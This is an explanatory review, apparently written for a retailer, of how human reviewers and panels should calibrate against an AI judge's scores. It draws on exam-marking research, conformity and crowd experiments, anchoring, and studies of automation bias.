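Training brought essay marks about half a mark closer to the team leader's, and marking also improved on an essay question the training hadn't covered. Holding a meeting added little. New examiners who attended one were further from the team leader's marks on the essays (1.81 marks, against 1.51 for those who didn't attend), while experienced examiners who attended were slightly closer (1.46 against 1.59). On the four-mark question, accuracy got worse with or without a meeting, and new examiners who attended one did worst.

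The small differences between the groups are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the analysis treated every mark as independent, although only about two dozen people did the marking. The team leaders had little experience of running such meetings. The same person trained the examiners and supplied the marks used to test them, so the experiment measures whether examiners learned a particular leader's standard, which an exam board wants only if that standard is right.

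Earlier experiments support this. Raikes and colleagues describe one by Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004) with experienced history examiners. Some meetings let the examiners agree on an interpretation of the mark scheme, while in others the principal examiner tried to impose one. Neither kind made marking more reliable. Greatorex and Bell (2008) found that a meeting on its own had little effect on experienced biology examiners. Meetings may help beginners more. In a study of mathematics and physics marking, graduates with no teaching or examining experience improved much more than experienced examiners on questions that were harder to mark, though written training might have helped them just as much.

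Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review, suggests that keeping teachers engaged may be a better reason to hold meetings than improving accuracy. For the retailer, the evidence favours starting with individual feedback and written explanations of correct scores. The retailer could then hold meetings only for cases that show the scoring guide is unclear.

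### What a second marker adds

Double marking, in which two people mark everything, is an old idea. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1949 study by Wiseman in which four examiners independently marked each essay from the 11-plus, a school entrance exam, and their marks were combined. *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE* argues that if experienced examiners are scarce, a board could pair people whose marks are too unreliable on their own but satisfactory when combined. However, Dickens reports in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that Ofqual did not find the case for double marking compelling, partly because of the staff it would take.

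Boards in England use blind double marking on a sample of longer answers, mainly to monitor examiners. Rhead and colleagues describe two ways of settling the final mark. Some boards give the student the higher mark, unless the two are too far apart. Others always use a senior examiner as the second marker and award the senior's mark, so the first mark is used only to check the first examiner.

Giving the higher mark loses the benefit of the second opinion, though it sounds generous. Suppose two markers are unbiased, make independent errors and are each typically off by 2 marks. The last row of the table uses the earlier anchoring model, with a weight of 0.6 on the mark the second marker sees.

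| How the board sets the final mark | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0 | 2.0 |
| Average of two blind marks | 0 | 1.4 |
| Higher of two blind marks | +1.1 | 2.0 |
| Mark of a second marker who saw the first mark | 0 | 1.4 |

A second marker who sees the first mark roughly averages it with their own opinion, so the final mark is about as accurate as the average of two blind marks. But most of the disagreement between the markers disappears. If the board investigated every gap of more than 3 marks, it would examine 29% of answers under blind marking, but fewer than 1% if the second marker saw the first mark. Two people would then appear to have confirmed many doubtful marks.

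Real examiners do seem to be influenced by marks they can see. At one exam board, senior examiners' marks were closer to examiners' marks on live scripts, which showed the examiner's marks and comments, than on clean photocopies. The comparison can't show how much of this difference came from seeing the marks, because senior examiners had also set the marks for the photocopies in advance.

Sometimes a board wants the first mark to carry weight. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* compared four ways of handling a challenge to a mark:

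- A reviewer sees the original mark and changes it only if it can't be justified.
- A reviewer does the same, but the original mark stands if the new one is within a tolerance, such as 3 marks.
- A new examiner marks the script blind.
- Two examiners mark the script blind and settle any difference between them.

If an essay could reasonably get either 12 or 15, a blind re-mark gives a student with a 12 a second chance at the 15, which students who didn't challenge their marks don't get. Keeping the original mark if it was reasonable avoids this unfairness but makes real mistakes harder to correct. The retailer would face the same choice if agents could challenge an AI judge's scores.

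### Comparing scripts instead of scoring them

Comparative judgement avoids marks altogether. A judge sees two scripts and chooses the better one, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is strict or generous. A statistical model then estimates a quality for each script from many such choices. If scripts A and B have qualities a and b, the usual formula is:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

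When judges compare two equally good scripts, each wins half the time. A script one unit better than the other wins 73% of the time, and one two units better wins 88%. Software finds the quality scores that make the judges' choices most likely. Comparing each of 1,000 scripts ten times takes 5,000 decisions, because each decision covers two scripts. The resulting scale has no pass mark, so somebody still has to set one.

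The high reliability figures that supporters cite can be misleading. If ten people have judged each script, it is unfair to compare the result with a single examiner's mark, because averaging ten examiners' marks would also raise reliability.

A more technical objection is that adaptive schemes, which save time by pairing scripts that seem similar so far, can make random judgements look consistent. Suppose judges compare four identical essays and choose at random. If the pairs are fixed in advance as A–B, C–D, A–C and B–D, there is a one-in-eight chance that the choices form a loop, such as A over B, B over D, D over C and C over A. A loop is a sign that the judgements are unreliable. If the software instead pairs the two winners of the first round with each other, and likewise the two losers, a loop can't occur, so some ranking always fits every choice even though the choices were random.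 Having a separate group of judges repeat the whole exercise is a better test of reliability, just as comparing separate grant panels is.

In 2025, No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, introduced AI judges to do the comparing. Two of its staff, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), illustrate the limits of reliability in *The black box of AI assessment* with a ten-word spelling test. Markers would all agree on the scores, but the test shows little about how well a student writes.

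No More Marking's newer system for mock exams, described in *Double Marker*, combines AI comparisons with human marks. The AI ranks all the scripts, and teachers mark a sample using the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's results. Software then fits the AI's scale to the teachers' marks. The AI's ranking also serves as a check on the teachers, because No More Marking sends a teacher's mark to a senior marker if it is very different from the AI's.

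### How exam bodies use AI markers

England doesn't allow AI to be the only marker in regulated qualifications. The rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) suggests that if AI were the main marker, people could mark all the answers a second time, mark only some of them, or monitor the statistics. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement would be enough, and sees more immediate promise in using AI to check human marking. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that the present appeals system, which relies on human reviews, would be hard to run if AI had given the original mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students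 to cheat* (2026).

New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, has gone further. Since May 2025, it has used AI to mark a national writing test that students typically take in Year 10. If the human and AI marks differ, the human mark prevails, NZQA's chief executive told 1News (*AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests*, 2025). In the first round, 43 experienced markers scored 20,128 responses without seeing the AI's scores. They concentrated on responses near the pass mark and those the AI had scored with low confidence. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* credits AI and other changes with getting results out 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024.

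Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, evaluated a newer model that NZQA used in its first assessment round of 2026. People blind-marked about 30% of scripts, and the rest had only an AI mark. The human-marked scripts were about 10,000 near the pass mark, about 5,500 that the software had flagged and up to 1,000 with very high or low scores.

Each response gets a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. The AI gave the same score as the human marker 79.6% of the time, and was within one point 99.8% of the time. Because the reviewers studied scripts that NZQA had selected as risky, these figures don't describe the AI's performance on all scripts. Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts.

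Agreement within one point is also easy to reach when most scores are similar. In the weakest result from late 2025, for content on one question, the AI matched the human score 65.9% of the time. Giving every response a 3 would have matched it 64.2% of the time and been within one point 95% of the time. These percentages alone don't show that the AI ranked responses far better than a constant score of 3 would. Its kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.63, while a constant score would get zero.

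The 2026 model also distinguished between the qualities of a piece of writing less well than people did. Its scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers. A student with good ideas in a muddled order might therefore get a reasonable total but misleading feedback from the AI.

Checking scripts near the pass mark makes sense because small errors matter most there. The AI's total for a response was typically off by 1.2 points out of 16. An error of that size could easily change the result for a student one point above the pass mark, but would hardly ever do so for a student ten points above it.

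Given the high agreement, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could check fewer of these borderline scripts, or let people review the AI's scores instead of marking blind. Reviewing visible scores might save time, but it would make future agreement figures hard to interpret, since some of the agreement would come from anchoring. NZQA also retrains the model on a selection of human-marked scripts, so if the AI's scores had influenced those marks, the model would be trained partly on its own errors. If NZQA does let reviewers see the scores, it could still have a few hundred randomly chosen borderline scripts marked blind to measure how much seeing the AI's score changes reviewers' marks.

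## When does discussion make reviewers copy one another?

Exam markers do most of their work alone, so they have few chances to copy one another. Reviewers in a calibration meeting often change their scores after hearing from each other. This improves their judgements if someone passes on a fact the others didn't know, but does harm if reviewers give up a correct score to match the group.

### Learning from others or going along with them

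Suppose the reviewer who gave the kettle answer 55 moves to 74 during the meeting. The record shows the same change whatever the reason. A colleague may have convinced them that no agent could have granted the refund. They may have seen two higher scores and assumed that the others had noticed something. Or they may still think 55 is right but not want to hold up the meeting.

*Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, distinguishes wanting to fit in from believing that others know better. A private score straight after the meeting would expose reviewers who only wanted to fit in, but not those who trusted the others' numbers without understanding the reason. To identify the second group, the retailer could have everyone score a similar refusal alone a week later. A reviewer who understood the argument will apply it again, while one who deferred may go back to 55.

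Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the effect of information from the effect of being in a group. Their 58 participants gave an opinion on a local political issue. Some then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, while others only read information that contradicted their opinion. In the discussion group, 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who only read. Social pressure might explain the gap, but people can also get answers to their particular doubts in a discussion, which they can't get from reading alone.

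### One person against a unanimous group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a group that was plainly wrong. In the basic version, eight male students looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Seven of them were actors, and the real participant spoke at or near the end. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all the actors gave the same wrong answer.

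When actors gave wrong answers, 123 participants also answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, according to Franzen and Mader (2023) in *The power of social influence*. People who did the task without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. About three-quarters of participants went along with the actors at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such results, emphasizes that roughly two-thirds of the answers were independent and that some participants never gave in.

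Asch interviewed his participants and found that some had gone along with the majority because they had decided it must be right, while others knew the correct answer but didn't want to stand out.

A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. When one actor gave the correct answer, participants followed the majority only about 5% of the time. When the dissenter instead chose a worse line than the majority did, participants followed the majority about 9% of the time, so the dissenter didn't have to agree with them to reduce conformity. If the dissenter later joined the majority, conformity returned. One opponent had little effect, two or three had much more, and adding others made no further difference. A reviewer opposed by just two colleagues may therefore feel considerable pressure.

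These results give some support to asking one reviewer to make the best case for the AI's score. But Asch's participants thought the dissenter was sincere, whereas a panel knows that an assigned advocate was told to argue for the score.

Later experiments mostly confirm Asch's findings, with somewhat smaller effects on average. Franzen and Mader cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25%. In their own replication in Switzerland, which had 202 usable participants and five actors per group, the error rate was 33%. Paying one Swiss franc per correct answer reduced it to 25%.

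Paying reviewers for accuracy may not reduce copying when judgements are harder. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people heard two actors give wrong answers before identifying figures they had seen. When the task was easy, rewards for accuracy roughly halved conformity. When it was difficult, rewards increased conformity, presumably because participants who badly wanted to be right relied more on the others. Scoring a customer-service answer is more like the difficult task, so a bonus for accuracy could lead the retailer's reviewers to copy more. However, the experiment was small, and other studies of payment have found different results.

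Franzen and Mader also asked political questions that have no correct answer. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said the opposite. A panel deciding how many of the 15 courtesy points an answer deserves might be swayed in a similar way. Choosing strong-minded reviewers may not prevent this, because neither intelligence nor self-esteem clearly predicted who conformed on the line task.

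### How sensible people can copy a mistake

People can copy one another even if they care only about being right. Economists call one form of this an information cascade. It can begin when people announce their verdicts in turn and later speakers hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

In a simple example, reviewers are deciding whether an answer broke company policy. Before reading it, they think a breach is as likely as not. Each reviewer's own impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others'. The answer did not break the policy, but the first two reviewers happen to get the wrong impression.

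| Speaker | Own impression | Verdicts already heard | Probability of a breach, given both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Breach | None | 70% | Breach |
| Second | Breach | One for breach | 84% | Breach |
| Third | No breach | Two for breach | 70% | Breach |
| Fourth | No breach | Three for breach | 70% | Breach |

The third reviewer has two impressions in favour of a breach and one against. If there was a breach, the probability of that combination is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If there wasn't, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability of a breach is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, so the third reviewer rationally ignores their own impression.

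The third reviewer would have said "breach" whatever their own reading of the case, so the fourth learns nothing from that answer. The same is true of everyone who follows, so twenty reviewers could agree on the strength of two people's evidence.

How much damage this does depends on the size of the panel. With three reviewers, the majority verdict is wrong 21.6% of the time whether they vote blind or in turn, because once the first two agree, the third can't change the outcome. With nine, the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time if they vote blind and 16.0% if they speak in turn. (This assumes that a reviewer who sees the evidence as evenly balanced follows their own impression.)

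A cascade can hide an objection even in a panel of three. If the retailer re-examines any case to which a reviewer objects, a case won't be re-examined when the third reviewer stays silent. Giving reasons can stop a cascade, since a fourth reviewer who hears that the first two relied on the same misread sentence can discount both their verdicts. Scores also reveal more than verdicts, because a doubtful third reviewer might give 62 where a confident one would give 40.

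### What groups talk about, and where they end up

Discussion can also cause group polarisation, in which people who lean one way beforehand tend to lean further that way afterwards. For example, reviewers who scored an answer 40, 44 and 48 might settle on 35, which no average of their scores could produce.

A more extreme score can be justified if each reviewer found a different fault, because the answer is then worse than any of them realised, and 35 may be fair. If they all found the same fault, hearing about it three times is no reason to lower the score. Polarisation can also happen because people compare themselves with the group and want to be at least as firm. Daniel Isenberg concluded in a 1986 review that both arguments and comparison contribute, and that arguments usually have the larger effect. A facilitator could therefore list the distinct faults before anyone proposes a new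 score.

Groups also spend too much time on what everyone already knows, because shared facts have more chances to come up. If each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time.

Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies and more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the shared information than of the unshared, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups given a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

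If one reviewer gets the order history and another gets the record of what the customer did next, the panel may spend the meeting on the transcript that everyone has read, unless the facilitator asks each of them to report what only they have seen. If the documents are short, giving all of them to everyone would be safer.

### Three experiments on crowds

Experiments on crowds have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether people should share their opinions before someone averages them. Participants in these experiments estimate a quantity, learn something about others' estimates and then revise their own.

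In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. They worked in groups of 12 and gave five estimates per question. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They were paid for accuracy and couldn't talk to one another. Seeing others' estimates made their own much more alike and made the students more confident, but it didn't significantly improve the group's combined estimate.

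An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps interpret this result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. In the following example, the correct score is 70.

| | Ratings | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of individuals | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 75, 84 | 73 | 9 | 107 | 98 |
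| After | 70, 73, 76 | 73 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

The reviewers have become much more accurate individually, but their average is exactly as accurate as before, so an organisation that uses the average has gained nothing. It may also trust the result too much because the scores are so close together. If the correct score were 80, the revised ratings would have ruled it out, even though the original ratings showed it was possible.

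In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) responded to this experiment by letting people talk. Students gave private estimates, chatted online in groups of 8 to 10 for 90 seconds and then estimated again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. These results mainly measure individual accuracy, so they don't contradict Lorenz and colleagues' result about the group's combined estimate.

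In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested whether it mattered how evenly influence was distributed in a group. They placed people in online networks of 40. In some networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average estimate. In others, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than everyone else. Participants gave a first estimate and revised it twice.

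When influence was evenly spread, the error of the group's average fell by 10%, even though the estimates became much more alike. More accurate people changed their estimates less, so the others moved towards them. When one person was central, the result depended on that person's first estimate. The error of the average fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. A panel can't know in advance which will happen, because it doesn't know the correct answer.

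Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let groups reason together. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

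Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. A second try can't explain this, because people improved by less than 3% on the questions they hadn't discussed. However, one group's agreed answer was not detectably better than the average of five independent answers, and the large gains appeared only when the researchers combined several groups.

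Answers became more alike within groups but further apart between groups, and grant reviewers' scores may do the same. In Navajas and colleagues' study this helped, because the agreed answers were less biased and different groups' remaining errors partly cancelled out. For the retailer, four panels of five would mean 20 people discussing one case. That would hardly be worthwhile for a single kettle, but it might be for a new line in the scoring guide that changes 1,000 scores a day.

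### Why the results differ

The explanation lies partly in what people exchanged. Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw only numbers, while Navajas and colleagues' could explain them. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had agreed. People can misreport how they reached a decision, but the groups were also more accurate than any of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person.

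Whether discussion helps also depends on the first estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that conversation gives some people more influence than others. If influential people are no more accurate than anyone else, discussion should help when most first estimates are on the same side of their average as the truth.

Suppose the correct score is 70 and five reviewers give 40, 66, 68, 72 and 74. Their average is 64, and four of the five are above it, so whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull the group up towards 70. Suppose instead that the correct score is 76 and the reviewers give 62, 64, 66, 68 and 100. Their average is 72, and only one reviewer is above it, so whoever dominates will probably pull the group down, away from 76.

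Becker and colleagues tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, and the rest exchanged only numerical estimates. When most people's first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth, chatting made the average more accurate in 69% of groups. When most were on the other side, it did so in 40%. Where people started made little difference in groups that exchanged only estimates. There is weaker evidence that chatting improved accuracy more than exchanging estimates in the first situation and less in the second, because neither direct comparison in the new experiment was statistically clear.

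*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found a related pattern. Groups did better with concentrated influence when the first estimates included a few enormous ones, which distort a plain average, and with evenly spread influence when they didn't. The retailer's scale runs only from 0 to 100, which rules out such enormous estimates, so its panels probably have less to gain from letting one person dominate.

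Estimating a tower's height also differs from judging service, because someone can justify a height by counting floors and others can check the reasoning. The crowd experiments are therefore a better guide to discussions of whether an answer followed the refund policy than to discussions of how courteous it was.

### More confident after talking

A panel that has reached agreement may be harder to correct. In an experiment by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, 252 people estimated nine facts about US geography, population and trade, either alone or in pairs after discussion. They then saw estimates from other people or pairs and could revise their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* reports that the pairs were more confident and less willing to take outside advice. The pairs were slightly more accurate at first, but this advantage disappeared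 after the revisions. Their estimates would have been significantly better if they had listened more to the advice.

The pairs' extra confidence would be reasonable if it reflected better information, but their small initial advantage didn't justify ignoring everyone else. A calibration panel could make the same mistake by ignoring an expert's score or another panel's decision. The retailer should therefore collect outside opinions before the panel agrees on a score, and shouldn't treat the panel's confidence as evidence that the score is right.

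### How well the remedies work

Private ratings before discussion are the easiest remedy to justify, because they preserve each reviewer's independent opinion and let the retailer go back to the original average. It is less clear whether they stop reviewers from conforming later. All the crowd experiments described here began with private estimates, so none shows what would have happened without them. Grant reviewers also write down scores before they meet, but the scores within a panel still converge.

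Anonymous display, in which the facilitator shows the scores without names, should reduce the fear of standing out. Asch found less conformity when the participant wrote down answers instead of saying them aloud. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that anonymity reduced conformity but didn't eliminate it. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial influence in an anonymous experiment, even on purely logical questions. Anonymity can't stop people from believing that a mistaken majority knows better. In a panel of three, reviewers may also recognise one another's arguments, so anonymity would protect them less than it protects strangers online.

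The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, combines private ratings and anonymity with repeated rounds. In the kettle case, it would work like this:

1. The three reviewers privately submit their scores of 78, 74 and 55, with reasons.
2. The facilitator circulates the scores and reasons without names.
3. Each reviewer privately submits a new score, which may be the same as before.
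4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle, and then takes the mean or median.

Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright in which Delphi groups usually did better than both independent individuals and ordinary discussion groups. A more recent experiment by Becker and colleagues was less favourable. Exchanging numbers over several rounds made the average more accurate in only 45% of groups, which is consistent with no effect, but participants never saw one another's reasons. Gürçay and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a Delphi group that received reasons as well as numbers was more accurate than one that received only numbers. If the retailer tries Delphi, reviewers should therefore see one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

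Changing the speaking order has the weakest support. Cascade theory suggests that early speakers matter most, so a panel might ask its least senior member to begin. In the machine-learning conference experiment, however, having the most positive or most negative reviewer open the discussion made no clear difference to decisions. How much people speak may matter more. Becker and colleagues found that discussion was more likely to improve a group's average estimate when the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of that average as the correct answer, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than others. The researchers recommend equal participation, though their experiment didn't test it. A facilitator could easily give each reviewer two minutes to speak before opening the discussion.

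A private final vote lets reviewers use what they have learned without having to agree in public. The most direct evidence comes from Navajas and colleagues, who found that averaging the answers people gave privately after discussion was more accurate overall than averaging the groups' agreed answers, although the result varied between questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers more limited support. People and language models read debates between two AI systems and judged which side was right. A weighted vote did best among the ways of combining several people's judgements. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, though much of that gain may come from reading the debate rather than from the voting method.

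Carro and colleagues also found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong adopted the correct one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds in addition to letting them vote privately.

A private vote can also show the retailer when reviewers only appear to agree. If three reviewers agree aloud on 75 and then privately enter 76, 74 and 57, the one who entered 57 still has an objection. The facilitator should ask that reviewer to put the objection in writing before anyone changes the AI's score.

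## How far does seeing the AI's judgement first sway a reviewer?

Keeping reviewers apart stops them from copying one another, but a reviewer working alone can still copy the AI judge. People who see an AI's estimate typically move their own about halfway towards it. That helps if the AI is the better judge of the case and does harm otherwise, and people often can't tell whether it is.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

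The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from a first value and don't adjust it far enough.

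An anchor has more effect if it comes early. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people saw a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. When the number came first, the average estimate lay 51% of the way from that number to the true value. When it came afterwards, the average estimate lay 68% of the way. With an anchor of 52 and a correct score of 75, the average estimates would be about 64 and 68.

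An AI judge's score isn't a random number, so a reviewer usually should move towards it somewhat. Researchers measure how far people move with the judge-advisor design, in which a person gives an estimate, sees advice and then revises the estimate. (The "judge" here is the person, and the AI is the advisor.) The result is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

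Suppose the reviewer who scored the kettle answer 78 sees the AI's 52 and changes the score to 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 78) / (52 − 78), or 0.31. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its score. The measure is unreliable when the reviewer's first score is close to the AI's. If the first score is 53, moving to 50 gives a weight of 3.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites typical weights of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk. If the advisor and the person are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5.

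In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. In their new estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 when the experts had ten seconds per image. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because an expert's second estimate may be more accurate even without help, which would also bring it closer to that of any reasonably accurate AI.

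The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But it was less helpful for judging whether at least 25% of the cells were tumour cells, which the accuracy of one kind of genetic test depends on. Experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Some would have happened without the AI, since an unsure expert may cross the line on any second look. Even so, a smaller average error doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions at the retailer's threshold of 60.

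### Too much weight or too little

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's judgement when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment that measured both. Its 348 participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, saw an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every task. The table shows what people who saw a single AI did when it disagreed with their first answer.

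| Task | Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Reoffending | 27% | 64% |
| Dating | 44% | 58% |

People relied on equally accurate AIs to very different degrees depending on the task. Some participants wrote that they couldn't let an AI take responsibility for a prediction about reoffending, and others thought it judged dating too mechanically. The retailer's reviewers might defer to the AI on whether an answer followed company policy but overrule it on courtesy, regardless of how accurate it was on each.

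Over-reliance is partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that people often don't analyse the recommendations they see, which can lead them to ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

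Experience only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If an AI judge performs well in its first week, reviewers could likewise be unprepared for its later mistakes.

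Training may not be enough to prevent this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Doctors who received erroneous recommendations had diagnostic scores 14 percentage points lower than doctors who received error-free ones, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both experiments used planted errors, so they show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would get it at work.

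Other experiments found the opposite problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that median scores were 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions.

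People may also reject advice to protect their image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. They followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often when they were made more concerned about how they looked to others. The answers they chose instead were right only about 25% of the time. Reviewers who want to look independent could make the same mistake, which is another reason not to set a target for the number of adjustments.

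### An assistant that quotes its evidence

Being able to check an AI's reasons quickly should help reviewers rely on it more sensibly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. If a person sued by a debt collector doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, but only if the collector's documents meet certain legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each case, and the files average 55 pages.

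The assistant used a language model to find relevant passages and recommend whether the case met each of seven requirements. It quoted its evidence, and users could open the original page. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. The answer key was the majority verdict of three other trained law students.

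With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 26%, or 12.8 seconds. The next table shows how many defective cases students caught and how often they wrongly rejected valid ones.

| Type of defect | Defective cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it | Valid cases rejected without it | Valid cases rejected with it |
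|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 | 7% | 9% |
| Requires an amended filing | 44 | 38 | 39 | 31% | 18% |

Most of the extra defects caught involved the amount of the debt. The assistant's other main benefit was preventing false alarms. Only one more of the most serious defects was caught, which is too few to show that the assistant helps find them.

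Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some in cases that students without it got right. These losses affected few cases per requirement and were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations. The assistant alone would have been right about 93% of the time. Students using it were only about one percentage point more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

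The design may have exaggerated the gain. The software marked any requirement a student hadn't finished as satisfied, so slower students could miss defects by running out of time. Four hours of work also can't show whether people would still check the quotations after several months. For the retailer, a similar tool could show the refund rule next to the sentence that breaks it, but the quotations wouldn't help the reviewer find evidence the AI overlooked.

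### Advice from several AIs

Instead of adding reviewers, the retailer could show one reviewer the scores of several AI judges. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this by giving some participants advice from three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Participants did better with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks, with no clear difference on reoffending. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

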